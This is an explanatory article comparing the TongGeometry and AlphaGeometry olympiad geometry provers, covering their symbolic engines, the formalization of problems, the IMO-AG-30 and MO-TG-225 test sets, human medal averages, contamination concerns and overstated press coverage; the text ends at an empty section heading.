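# TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry compared on International Mathematical Olympiad geometry

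## The two systems and the claim made in January 2026

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry are computer programs that prove theorems of plane geometry at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry in January 2024. A group from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University published TongGeometry in Nature Machine Intelligence on 26 January 2026. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in a set from past IMOs. AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of them.

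According to the preprint that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) had posted under the same title, TongGeometry ran on a machine with 32 processor cores and a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and took no longer than 38 minutes on any problem. Holly Chik's story for the South China Morning Post, which Peking University reposted as *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026), reports that the Chinese system beat its US competitors in "less than half the time", according to its developers. That attribution matters because the claim compares the 38 minutes TongGeometry took on its slowest problem with a 90-minute limit that AlphaGeometry kept to on larger hardware.

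### What an olympiad geometry problem asks

An IMO paper has six problems, each marked from 0 to 7, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Usually two of the six are geometry problems. These describe a figure, and contestants must prove that it has some property, such as that three points lie on a line or two angles are equal.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, begins with an example far easier than any IMO problem. In a triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A solver that knows the rules for congruent triangles but not this theorem is stuck, because the figure contains only one triangle and nothing to compare it with. Joining A to D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD.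 AB equals AC by assumption, BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, and both triangles share AD. Three pairs of equal sides make the triangles congruent, so angles ABD and ACD are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

The point D is an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention but the proof needs. Whether a proof needs one depends on the rules the solver starts with. The Greek geometer Pappus proved the same theorem without adding anything, by comparing the triangle ABC with its mirror image ACB, and a program that could make that comparison would not need D. Trinh and colleagues note that good constructions must depend on the details of the deduction program. This matters when comparing AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry, because they deduce differently.

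In real olympiad problems the useful point is much harder to spot, and there are infinitely many candidates. AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 3 from the 2015 IMO adds three points and takes 109 logical steps, according to DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024). Sometimes more than one choice of point works. Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO starts from a triangle ABC with an inscribed circle centred at I, defines five more points using tangents, midpoints and the circumscribed circle, and asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees. TongGeometry and DeepMind's later program, AlphaGeometry 2, both found a proof, but they added different points. TongGeometry extended the segment AI beyond I by its own length and used the new end point, which is also the auxiliary point in the official solution. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that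 the angle AEB is a right angle (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

### The loop that both programs share

Before either prover can work on a problem, someone must translate it from English into a domain-specific language, a formal language with a small set of statements such as "these points lie on a line" or "these segments are equal". In AlphaGeometry's language, the goal of the isosceles problem is written `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. TongGeometry has its own language, so Zhang and colleagues had to translate every test problem from one language into the other before they could compare the two programs. Neither prover can solve a problem that its language cannot express.

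After the translation, a symbolic engine, a program with no learned parts, derives facts from the diagram by fixed rules. The classic design is the deductive database (DD), which applies a list of geometric if-then rules (if three pairs of sides are equal, the triangles are congruent) to the known facts until no new fact appears. AlphaGeometry's engine adds algebraic reasoning (AR), which writes equalities of angles, ratios and lengths as linear equations and solves them. This handles what contestants call angle chasing, in which they relate one angle to others step by step around the figure. AlphaGeometry alternates between the two components, passing new facts from each to the other, and papers write the combination as DD+AR. TongGeometry's engine is a redesigned deductive database, labelled simply DD.

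The deduction closure of a diagram is everything an engine can derive from that diagram. If the closure contains the statement to be proved, the program traces back the facts that led to it and writes them down as the proof. In AlphaGeometry this stage takes from a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

If the goal is not in the closure, running the engine longer will not help, because it has already derived all it can. The program then uses a language model, the same sort of neural network that chatbots run on, but trained to continue a formal description of a problem with one more construction, such as "D is the midpoint of BC". Work on TongGeometry calls this network the policy model, and the name also fits AlphaGeometry's single language model. The program adds the proposed object to the diagram and runs the engine again. If the larger closure still does not contain the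 goal, the model proposes another construction, and the loop continues until the program finds a proof or reaches a preset limit.

People call both systems neuro-symbolic because of this division of labour. A network that often guesses badly can still be useful, because the engine makes every deduction. A pointless construction wastes computing time but cannot put a false step into the proof.

A single guess is rarely enough, so the programs explore many partial solutions at once. AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, choosing those whose constructions its language model scores highest. TongGeometry makes this choice with a second language model, the value model, which estimates how many more constructions are needed before the engine can finish.

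Running times alone are hard to compare because the machine affects both how many lines a program can follow and how fast its engine runs. This comparison therefore uses the core-hour, which is one processor core working for one hour. A TongGeometry run that keeps all 32 cores busy for the full 38 minutes uses about 20 core-hours, not counting the graphics card.

The 30 problems in the headline result form IMO-AG-30, which Trinh and colleagues assembled by translating the IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards that their formal language could express. The TongGeometry paper introduced MO-TG-225, a set of 225 problems from a range of olympiads. IMO-AG-50 covers the IMO itself most broadly. It contains all 45 geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024, which DeepMind's researchers wrote as 50 items for their paper on AlphaGeometry 2.

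### From January 2024 to January 2026

AlphaGeometry came out in Nature on 17 January 2024. Trieu Trinh, Yuhuai Wu, Quoc Le, He He and Thang Luong wrote the paper while working at Google DeepMind and the computer science department of New York University. The previous best method on the 30 problems, Wu's method, had solved ten. It turns a figure into polynomial equations and involves no learning. DeepMind released the code and the trained model, so other groups could run AlphaGeometry on problems they chose, as the Beijing group later did.

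Six months later, on 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, a system for other branches of mathematics, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the one about two angles, in 19 seconds after receiving the formal translation.

The TongGeometry preprint followed in December 2024. ("Tong" is Chinese for "general".) Its eight authors came from BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Chi Zhang was first author, and Zhang, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu were the corresponding authors. The preprint already reported the score of 30 out of 30, the time of 38 minutes and the graphics card used. The result that made headlines in January 2026 was therefore about thirteen months old, but it had now been published in a peer-reviewed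 journal.

In February 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) described DeepMind's second system in full. The researchers tested it mainly on their larger IMO set, but it also solved all 30 problems in the original set. Their results table lists TongGeometry at 30 as well, citing the preprint. The TongGeometry preprint therefore reported a perfect score on this set about two months earlier. The AlphaGeometry 2 paper appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research later in 2025.

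DeepMind's current geometry prover had matched TongGeometry's main score almost a year before the TongGeometry article reached print. The article instead compares TongGeometry with the first AlphaGeometry, the January 2024 program that solved 25 problems. That choice was fair, because the first AlphaGeometry was the published standard when the Beijing group did its experiments, and the group could run it themselves. But a lead of 30 to 25 over that program does not show whether TongGeometry was ahead of DeepMind in 2026.

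In July 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote had become the first AI to earn a perfect score on a whole IMO paper, including algebra and combinatorics.

### How the press worded the result

Most of the news coverage was less precise than the article. China Daily wrote that TongGeometry can solve all IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward in 38 minutes or less. Yang's report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *全球首个!国产AI出的题被收入高规格人类数学竞赛*, extended this to all the olympiad geometry problems of nearly 25 years. The result covers 30 problems from the 2000 to 2022 contests, and the set includes only problems that fit AlphaGeometry's formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues count 45 geometry problems at the IMO between 2000 and 2024.

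The authors had grown more careful by then. Their preprint described TongGeometry as "outperforming gold medalists for the first time", but the journal abstract says only that it outperformed average top human competitors "on this specific dataset". Chik quotes them as saying they do not claim it surpasses an average gold medallist in geometry generally. Her story is the most exact of the press reports. It gives the hardware each system used, names the period the 30 problems come from, and attributes the comparison to the developers, though it leaves out AlphaGeometry 2.

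That omission matters more when the claim is bigger. China Daily reported that TongGeometry fully outperformed international benchmarks, "including DeepMind's AlphaGeometry", and a longer version of the Science and Technology Daily report, by Yang (2026), said that the work had surpassed the top international level, represented by DeepMind, across the board. The scores do favour TongGeometry over the 2024 AlphaGeometry on this set of problems, but no comparison supported extending the claim to DeepMind's best geometry prover at the time.

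TongGeometry also proposes new olympiad problems, which AlphaGeometry was not built to do. Its developers submitted ten to competitions in 2024, and three were accepted or shortlisted. According to the preprint, one became the only geometry problem in the Beijing round of the National High School Mathematics League, and the other two were shortlisted for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, which coaches of the American IMO team organise. China Daily instead placed all three in the Beijing district of a Chinese olympiad.

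## The two test sets and the human averages

TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, which covers about two-thirds of the geometry problems from the IMO between 2000 and 2022. Trinh and colleagues built this set to test AlphaGeometry because existing collections for computer provers left out olympiad geometry, which was hard to describe in general-purpose proof languages such as Lean. They wrote the problems in a small language from older interactive geometry programs, and the remaining third were left out because that language could not express them.

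### The 28 problems inside IMO-AG-30 and the 14 outside it

The set has 30 items but only 28 contest problems. The *imo_ag_30* documentation page for Newclid, a later prover that builds on AlphaGeometry's engine, explains that Problem 2 of 2002 and Problem 1 of 2008 each became two items because the original software could not handle problems with more than one goal. The second 2008 item contains the first, according to Newclid's *JGEX problems datasets*, so the two are hardly separate tests.

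Chervonyi and colleagues count 45 geometry problems, 42 of them from 2022 or earlier. IMO-AG-30 lacks 14 of those 42. Six of the 14 involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points. For example, Problem 1 of 2006 requires a proof that one distance is never smaller than another, which neither AlphaGeometry's language nor AlphaGeometry 2's can express.

Five more problems can be written in AlphaGeometry 2's language but not in the first AlphaGeometry's, which has only nine kinds of statement. These statements cover equal lengths, perpendicular and parallel lines, three points on a line, four points on a circle, equal angles, equal ratios, and an angle or a ratio with a given value. None of them can express a question about an unknown angle, which rules out Problem 4 of 2009. They also can't express a sum of lengths, which rules out Problem 4 of 2021, a proof that two sums of four lengths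 are equal.

The language also requires each point to be the intersection of at most two lines or circles, so that a program can draw the figure one point at a time. Chervonyi and colleagues give an example that breaks this rule: a triangle ABC whose incentre I, the centre of the inscribed circle, is twice as far from A as from B. The angle bisectors already fix I, so the distance condition restricts the triangle itself, and there is no general method for drawing such a figure.

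The last three of the 14, Problem 1 of 2005, Problem 2 of 2007 and Problem 3 of 2013, do seem to fit the language. Newclid's developers suggest that they were too difficult for AlphaGeometry's diagram builder, which handles figures poorly when they have more conditions than it needs to place the points.

These omissions make the test easier. Each day's three problems usually get progressively harder, so Problems 3 and 6 tend to be the hardest. Seven of the 14 missing problems were a Problem 3 or 6, compared with six of the 28 in the set.

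### One problem in words and in formal language

Problem 1 of the 2000 IMO is among the 30. The right-hand column of the table below shows its translation, taken from DeepMind's published code. A copy of the code's documentation is on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of research software.

| In words | In AlphaGeometry's language |
|---|---|
| Take a segment AB. | `a b = segment a b` |
| A circle with centre G1 touches AB at A. | `g1 = on_tline g1 a a b` |
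| A circle with centre G2 touches AB at B. | `g2 = on_tline g2 b b a` |
| The two circles meet at M and N. | `m = on_circle m g1 a, on_circle m g2 b` (and the same for `n`) |
| The line through M parallel to AB meets the first circle again at C. | `c = on_pline c m a b, on_circle c g1 a` |
| It meets the second circle again at D. | `d = on_pline d m a b, on_circle d g2 b` |
| AC and BD meet at E. | `e = on_line e a c, on_line e b d` |
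| AN and CD meet at P. | `p = on_line p a n, on_line p c d` |
| BN and CD meet at Q. | `q = on_line q b n, on_line q c d` |
| Prove that EP = EQ. | `? cong e p e q` |

The second row expresses tangency indirectly. The expression `on_tline g1 a a b` puts G1 on the line through A perpendicular to AB. A tangent is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact, so the circle centred at G1 and passing through A is tangent to AB at A. The formal version doesn't name the circles. Instead, a point lies on the first circle if it is as far from G1 as A is.

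The contest problem mentions two circles but not their centres. A contestant who wanted to use a centre would have to think of adding it, whereas the prover is given both because the circles can't be described in its language without them. The centres are an obvious addition here, so the help is small, but the translator has already done some of the construction.

Zhang and colleagues make a related point when discussing TongGeometry's limits. People who set olympiad problems often hide a simple construction behind a list of constraints, and finding it is part of the difficulty. Anyone who translates the problem into a sequence of constructions has to find it before the program starts. Chervonyi and colleagues similarly describe formalization as harder than translation between human languages, because it often means restating the problem in another form. In their test, Google's Gemini model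 formalized three-quarters of the 44 items that AlphaGeometry 2's language could express.

Restating a problem can also change what the solver has to prove. In Problem 1 of 2004, as worded on AoPS Wiki's *2004 IMO Problems*, ABC is an acute triangle, and the circle with diameter BC cuts AB at M and AC at N. O is the midpoint of BC, and the bisectors of angles BAC and MON meet at R. Contestants must prove that the circles through B, M, R and through C, N, R share a point on the side BC. The formal goal is only that the shared point P is on line BC, which would hold even if P lay beyond either end of the side.

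AlphaGeometry's proof of this version never used the fact that O is the midpoint of BC. It therefore proves a more general theorem, as Trinh and colleagues point out. They also note that the theorem does not guarantee that P lies between B and C, which the contest required.

Restating a problem can sometimes make it expressible in a program's language. The goal in Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO is to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees. Chervonyi and colleagues say that the first AlphaGeometry's language cannot express this because the problem adds angles. TongGeometry uses full angles, which measure the turn from one line to another and ignore multiples of 180 degrees. The two full angles add up to zero, so KIL equals XPY, the second angle read in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues gave TongGeometry this equality to prove. AlphaGeometry's language can also state that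 two directed angles are equal, so whether a problem counts as expressible may depend partly on who translates it.

### How much of IMO geometry each language covers

The published coverage figures use different totals. Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry's language covers 75% of IMO geometry problems since 2000, excluding combinatorial geometry, which deals with counts and arrangements of points and lines. Chervonyi and colleagues include all geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 contests and report coverage of 66% for the same language and 88% for AlphaGeometry 2's. The 66% and 88% correspond to 33 and 44 of the 50 items in IMO-AG-50.

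The Beijing group's journal article reports that TongGeometry solved 33 of 38 IMO geometry problems, or 86.8%. That percentage is about level with AlphaGeometry 2's, but it excludes five of the 43 problems the group counted. With those five included, coverage is 33 of 43, or 77%.

The figures to compare are therefore 66% for AlphaGeometry, 77% for TongGeometry and 88% for AlphaGeometry 2. They are still not fully comparable, because DeepMind counted items and the Beijing group counted problems. Counted by problem, AlphaGeometry 2's coverage is 39 out of 45, or 87%, so its lead barely changes.

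On the IMO as a whole, a prover can only solve problems that its language can express. This limit doesn't affect scores on IMO-AG-30, because every problem in the set fits AlphaGeometry's language. TongGeometry could get full marks there even though its own language leaves out nearly a quarter of the problems its developers counted.

### Where the bronze, silver and gold figures come from

Tables of results on IMO-AG-30 usually include human scores of 19.3 for the average bronze medallist, 22.9 for silver and 25.9 for gold. Zhang and colleagues also list 15.2 for the average contestant. These figures are calculated with a method from the AlphaGeometry paper, from marks that different contestants earned in different years, and no group of medallists sat the 30 problems as a test.

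Trinh and colleagues divided each mark by seven, so a contestant who got 4 out of 7 counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem. A program gets 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else.

The gold medalists' average of 25.9 is about six marks out of seven per item, and it could come from small deductions on many items, from a few unsolved items, or from a mixture. A contestant who earned 6 marks on all 30 items, losing one each time for a small gap in the argument, would have a rescaled total of 30 × 6/7, or 25.7. A program that produced 30 proofs with the same gaps would score 0. A contestant who solved 26 items perfectly and left the other four blank would score 26, and so would a program with the same record.

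AlphaGeometry's score of 25 is 0.9 below the gold medalists' average, but a gap that small means little because people and programs are scored by different rules. This difference matters less for TongGeometry's score of 30, since no conversion of the human marks could produce an average above 30.

The medallists' averages are probably somewhat higher than the same people would score on new problems of equal difficulty. The IMO awards medals on the total score for all six problems, including geometry, so a strong contestant who did unusually badly on the geometry problem was less likely to win gold and be counted in the gold average.

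Trinh and colleagues call the comparison approximate. They point out that contestants read the problems in ordinary language while the programs receive narrow formal translations, and that the IMO also tests algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Contestants also worked under a time limit and without calculators. The Beijing group's journal article likewise limits its claim to this one dataset.

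The human scores give a good reason for this caution. Chervonyi and colleagues also calculated averages for IMO-AG-50, and they describe IMO-AG-30 as a subset of it. Subtracting one set of totals from the other roughly shows how medallists did on the other 20 items.

| Average medallist | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 | The other 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 19.3 (64%) | 27.1 (54%) | 7.8 (39%) |
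| Silver | 22.9 (76%) | 33.9 (68%) | 11.0 (55%) |
| Gold | 25.9 (86%) | 40.9 (82%) | 15.0 (75%) |

The headline result is for IMO-AG-30, which leaves out 20 problems. Medallists of every colour did worse on those 20 than on the problems in IMO-AG-30, and bronze medallists did much worse. The 20 include problems from 2023 and 2024 as well as those that AlphaGeometry's language could not express, so the language does not account for the whole difference.

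Trinh and colleagues also tried a more direct comparison. They sent AlphaGeometry's proofs for both geometry problems from 2000 and both from 2015 to the coach of the US IMO team, an experienced marker, who recommended full marks for all of them. That makes 14 points out of 42 in each year, enough to pass the threshold for a medal. This comparison avoids the rescaling, but a human translator had still prepared the problems, and Trinh and colleagues chose those two years because AlphaGeometry had solved both geometry problems in each.

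### MO-TG-225 and the pool of 196 problems

The problems in MO-TG-225, the Beijing group's own test, come from many contests, so Zhang and colleagues had no consistent marks from which to calculate human averages. A few of the problems are well-known theorems, such as the theorem that three of a triangle's classical centres lie on one line, called the Euler line.

Trinh and colleagues had a second test set of 231 problems from textbooks, regional olympiads and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them, but less than half of MO-TG-225. Most of the difference is presumably because the problems in MO-TG-225 are harder, but translation may also contribute. IMO-AG-30 was originally written in AlphaGeometry's language and MO-TG-225 in TongGeometry's, and the Beijing group translated each set for the other program. An awkward translation can make a problem harder for an engine, so each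 program may have had some advantage on the set written in its own language.

Zhang and colleagues write that they selected the 225 problems in MO-TG-225 from a pool of 196, and they repeat this in the journal article. They do not explain how the selection can be larger than the pool. They may have split problems with several goals into separate items, as DeepMind's researchers did with the IMO problems. In that case, they would have to have used the whole pool, with splitting adding 29 items, or about 15 per 100 problems. The same ratio is 7 per 100 for IMO-AG-30 and 11 per 100 for IMO-AG-50. This explanation is possible, but it is a guess, and it fits poorly with the word "selected", which suggests that they used only part of the pool.

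The Beijing group also used the 196 problems in the pool to calculate statistics that guided TongGeometry as it generated billions of practice problems. The group then trained TongGeometry's language models on those practice problems. Zhang and colleagues state that no problem in MO-TG-225 appears in the training data.

Both statements can be true, because a test can influence a model in two ways. In the direct way, the training data contains a test problem and its solution, so the model can recall the construction, and a good score shows very little. The Beijing group says this did not happen.

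The indirect way is through the choice of practice material. Suppose a tutor has never seen the answers to an exam but knows how often each topic comes up in it, and sets exercises in the same proportions. The students still have to solve every exam question themselves, but their marks may overstate how well they would do on an exam with a different mix of topics. The 196 problems gave TongGeometry's training roughly this kind of information, and MO-TG-225 came from the same 196. TongGeometry's score on that set is therefore stronger evidence about problems like those 196 than about geometry problems in general. The same caution applies to IMO-AG-30 to the extent that the 196 include IMO problems or ones like them.

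Trinh and colleagues generated AlphaGeometry's practice problems from random figures, without using existing problems as a guide. They then rewrote the practice problems in a standard form and searched them for test problems. They found no problems from IMO-AG-30, but nearly 20 from an older collection, made up mostly of moderately difficult problems and well-known theorems, had appeared by chance. Chervonyi and colleagues also started from random figures for AlphaGeometry 2. They argue that this removes the risk of contamination by test problems, and contrast it with TongGeometry's reliance on existing problems.

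That contrast is fair for the practice problems, but AlphaGeometry 2's developers also used IMO problems. During training, they measured how well their models predicted solutions to IMO problems that AlphaGeometry had already solved, and they compared search settings by how many IMO problems each one solved. Choosing settings this way can also fit a system to its test, though probably less strongly than shaping billions of training examples.

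TongGeometry has another possible source of exposure, because the Beijing group built its two models by fine-tuning existing large language models, whose training text may include published solutions to old IMO problems. Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry's language model from scratch on synthetic proofs, but they raised the same concern about GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, when they tested it on the same set. A solution in ordinary prose would not give TongGeometry a proof in its own language, but it might make TongGeometry more likely to guess the right auxiliary point. This is less of a concern for Problem 4 of 2024, since Zhang and colleagues note that few written solutions existed when they trained TongGeometry.

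## The symbolic engines without any language model

Both programs can solve many olympiad problems without a language model. Zhang and colleagues report that TongGeometry's engine alone proved 18 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 and AlphaGeometry's proved 14. TongGeometry's lead was four problems with the engines alone and five with the full systems.

### From the given facts to the deduction closure

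Both engines work by forward chaining, which means they derive whatever follows from the given facts without using the goal to guide the search. One example is a theorem about the altitudes of a triangle, which are the lines through each corner perpendicular to the opposite side. In an acute triangle ABC, the altitude from B meets AC at D, the altitude from C meets AB at E, and the two altitudes cross at H. The goal is to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC.

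1. The engine stores the given facts: BD is perpendicular to AC, CE is perpendicular to AB, and H lies on both BD and CE.
2. Angles BDC and BEC are right angles, so they are equal. The same goes for angles ADH and AEH.
3. One rule turns equal angles over the same segment into a circle. It puts B, C, D and E on one circle, and A, D, E and H on another.
4. The reverse rule turns circles into equal angles. HAE equals HDE because A, D, E and H lie on a circle, and BDE equals BCE because B, C, D and E do.
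5. B, H and D lie on one line, so HDE and BDE are the same angle. Therefore HAE equals BCE.
6. This means that AH makes the same angle with AB as BC makes with CE. Since AB is perpendicular to CE, AH is perpendicular to BC.

The engine would also derive many facts that this proof doesn't need, for example that triangles ADE and ABC are similar. It always runs out of new facts eventually, because it adds no points and a fixed set of points allows only a limited number of statements. The order of the steps doesn't affect the final set of facts, since the engine never withdraws one.

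A goal that is missing from the closure may still be true. Baeta and Quaresma (2023), in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover*, point out that the number of theorems such a program can prove depends on the rules its developers choose. They add that the method, unlike Wu's method, is not a decision procedure, so it is not guaranteed to settle every question, even in principle.

As with Pappus's proof, the rules determine which problems need auxiliary constructions. If a problem mentions only A, B, C and H, the proof above needs D and E. Trinh and colleagues use this same theorem to illustrate how AlphaGeometry learns about such points. But Newclid now includes the theorem itself as a rule, according to its documentation page *Rules*. With that rule, an engine can reach the goal in one step, without D or E.

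### AlphaGeometry's rules and equations

The same page lists 43 rules from the original AlphaGeometry. They include the two circle rules used above, tests for similar and congruent triangles, and theorems about midpoints and parallel lines. To apply a rule, the engine searches the figure for points that satisfy all its conditions, then stores the conclusion.

If-then rules are clumsy for arithmetic, and a proof may have to add up a long chain of angles. AlphaGeometry leaves this work to its algebraic component, AR, which gives each line a direction, meaning its angle to a fixed horizontal axis, ignoring multiples of 180 degrees. If s(AB) stands for the direction of the line AB, then angle ABC is s(AB) − s(BC), and the statement that angles ABC and XYZ are equal becomes

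s(AB) − s(BC) − s(XY) + s(YZ) = 0.

AR takes logarithms of ratios to turn division into subtraction, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. For distances along a line, it uses a variable for each point's position on that line. It also keeps variables for constants, so it can work with a right angle or a ratio such as 5:12.

Every equality becomes a row in a matrix, with one column for each variable. A typical row contains two entries of +1, two of −1 and zeros elsewhere. AR applies Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding and subtracting equations to remove unknowns, to express some variables in terms of the others. It then checks which variables are equal and which pairs have equal differences. Each match is an equality of angles, ratios or lengths, some of them new.

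*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, a separate engine of the DD+AR type, and a practical way to do this last check. HAGeo writes the sum of every two variables in terms of the variables that remain after elimination, then looks for identical expressions. Sums work as well as differences because a − b = c − d is the same equation as a + d = c + b, and they halve the computation because a + b and b + a are the same sum.

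DD and AR use each other's results. For example, if DD deduces that AB is parallel to CD, AR adds the row s(AB) − s(CD) = 0 and may derive from it that two angles are equal. DD may then deduce that four points lie on a circle, which gives AR more angle equalities to add. When a proof uses a result from AR, the program solves a separate optimisation problem to find the smallest set of equations that produces it, so the written proof doesn't have to cite the whole matrix.

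### TongGeometry's engine

TongGeometry has no equation solver. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues give two proofs of Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO. Together, the proofs use nine types of fact: two names for the same line, two names for the same circle, equal lengths, midpoints, right angles, equal angles, equal ratios, similar triangles and congruent triangles.

The engine groups equal objects into equivalence classes. If one class contains angles 1 and 2 and another contains angles 3 and 4, a proof that angle 2 equals angle 3 merges the classes. All four angles are then equal, and the engine doesn't have to derive the six pairwise equalities separately. Lines and circles merge in the same way. In one of the proofs of the 2024 problem, step 19 establishes that Yf and Zf are the same line. The engine can then replace Yf with YZ as the side of an angle, as it does in step 22.

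AlphaGeometry similarly stores facts in a graph, where equal quantities connect to a shared node. Its directions also ignore multiples of 180 degrees, so TongGeometry's use of full angles is not a real difference either. The clearest design difference is that TongGeometry replaces AR with an index, which the engine uses to find stored angles by their sides and to combine adjacent angles.

### One angle chase, done both ways

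Suppose an engine's established facts include that angle ABC equals angle CDE and that angle CBD equals angle EDF. The adjacent angles ABC and CBD add up to ABD, and the adjacent angles CDE and EDF add up to CDF, so ABD equals CDF.

AR gets there by adding two rows:

| Equality | s(AB) | s(BC) | s(BD) | s(CD) | s(DE) | s(DF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC = CDE | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
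| CBD = EDF | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum: ABD = CDF | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The columns for BC and DE cancel. What remains is s(AB) − s(BD) = s(CD) − s(DF), the equation for ABD = CDF.

TongGeometry combines angle equalities by looking up shared sides. When it receives the equality CBD = EDF, it searches for stored angles that share a side with CBD and finds ABC, which shares BC. ABC equals CDE, and CDE shares the side DE with EDF. Because both pairs of angles share a side, the engine drops the shared sides, keeps the outer ones and stores ABD = CDF.

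The last step of TongGeometry's shorter proof of the 2024 problem has the same form. The engine has already derived AIK = PYX and AIL = PXY. The angles AIK and AIL share the side AI, and PYX and PXY share the line XY. Removing these shared lines leaves KIL = XPY, which was the goal. AlphaGeometry's original list of rules also contains this inference, but Newclid omits it and six other rules because AR already covers them.

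For a step like this, the lookup does everything that linear algebra does, but linear algebra is more general. An equality between two angles involves four directions. The lookup works here because the two equalities share two directions, which cancel and leave four. If they shared only one, six would be left, which is too many for an equality between two angles, so the engine would have no type of fact that could store the result.

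In some sets of four equalities, every two share exactly one direction. Adding any two or three of these equalities leaves six directions, but adding all four leaves only four, which gives a new equality between two angles. Gaussian elimination will find this equality, but a lookup that joins two equalities at a time will not. TongGeometry might still prove it another way, such as through similar triangles.

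Elimination can also involve dividing an equation by 2. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, the equalities a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d make both 2b and 2d equal to a + c, and AR concludes that b = d. This is always correct for logarithms of lengths. For directions, the equalities mean that lines in directions b and d each bisect an angle between lines in directions a and c. Two crossing lines have two bisectors, at right angles to each other, so b and d could differ by 90 degrees. An accurate figure is needed to tell which case applies, because the equations are the same in both.

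### Reading the order of points from a figure

TongGeometry keeps an accurate figure with coordinates for every point. The engine uses these coordinates to determine the order of points, such as whether one lies between two others, instead of proving it.

Full angles make this necessary less often. For two points P and Q on a circle through A and B, the ordinary angles APB and AQB are equal if P and Q are on the same side of AB, but add up to 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. As full angles they are equal in both cases, so one rule covers both. Order still matters when adding lengths or deciding which of two bisectors runs inside a triangle.

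A well-known false proof that every triangle is isosceles shows how an inaccurate figure can lead to a wrong conclusion. The proof takes the point P where the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC, and draws perpendiculars from P that meet the lines AB and AC at X and Y. Congruent triangles give AX = AY and XB = YC. The proof then assumes that X and Y both lie on the sides of the triangle, and adds these lengths to get AB = AC. That assumption is the only error. An accurate figure prevents it by showing that when AB and AC differ, one of the two points lies on a side and the other lies beyond the end of a side, so one of the sums should be a difference.

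But it does not make the reading a deduction. The engine has measured the order in one figure, so a proof that relies on it covers only figures with the same order. A complete solution must also cover any other arrangements or show that they can't occur. Contest problems often limit the possible arrangements, as the 2024 problem does by requiring AB < AC < BC. According to Zhang and colleagues, a gold medallist from that year's IMO judged both of TongGeometry's proofs of that problem correct.

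AlphaGeometry relies on its figure in much the same way. Newclid explains that its original rules for similar triangles compared the orientation of the two triangles without listing this as a condition. Some other rules did not state that three points must not lie on one line. Newclid's developers added both conditions to the rules. Duan and colleagues note that their own engine also needs such numerical checks and so assumes that coordinates for the whole figure are available.

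Duan and colleagues also found an error in a published AlphaGeometry proof, for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. Step 9 uses the equalities OPM = ONM and ODE = ONE to conclude that two other angles are equal. The angles ONM and ONE are the same only if M, N and E lie on one line, and the proof never establishes that. Duan and colleagues suspect an implementation mistake and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25. The language model could not have caused the error, because it only proposes constructions. Checking against a figure may not catch such an error, because a true conclusion looks right in any accurate drawing, whether or not the program has proved it.

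### What the engines solve alone

Zhang and colleagues ran both engines on both test sets, and Trinh and colleagues had earlier tested AlphaGeometry's engine with and without AR.

| Engine, with no language model | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, DD only | 7 (23%) | not reported |
| AlphaGeometry, DD+AR | 14 (47%) | 74 (33%) |
| TongGeometry, DD | 18 (60%) | 101 (45%) |

A lead of four problems out of 30 is not much evidence by itself, but the lead of 27 on the larger set is harder to attribute to a few unusual problems. On that set, TongGeometry's engine alone came within one problem of the 102 that AlphaGeometry solved with its language model.

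AlphaGeometry's scores of 7 and 14 come from an ablation, a test in which researchers remove part of a system to see how much it contributes. Adding AR to DD doubled the number of problems solved. TongGeometry's DD solved 18, which is more fairly compared with 14 than with 7, because its rules and index do much of the angle chasing that AlphaGeometry does with AR. The table therefore doesn't show that TongGeometry's DD is more than twice as good as AlphaGeometry's, or that algebra is unnecessary.

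### Possible reasons for the lead

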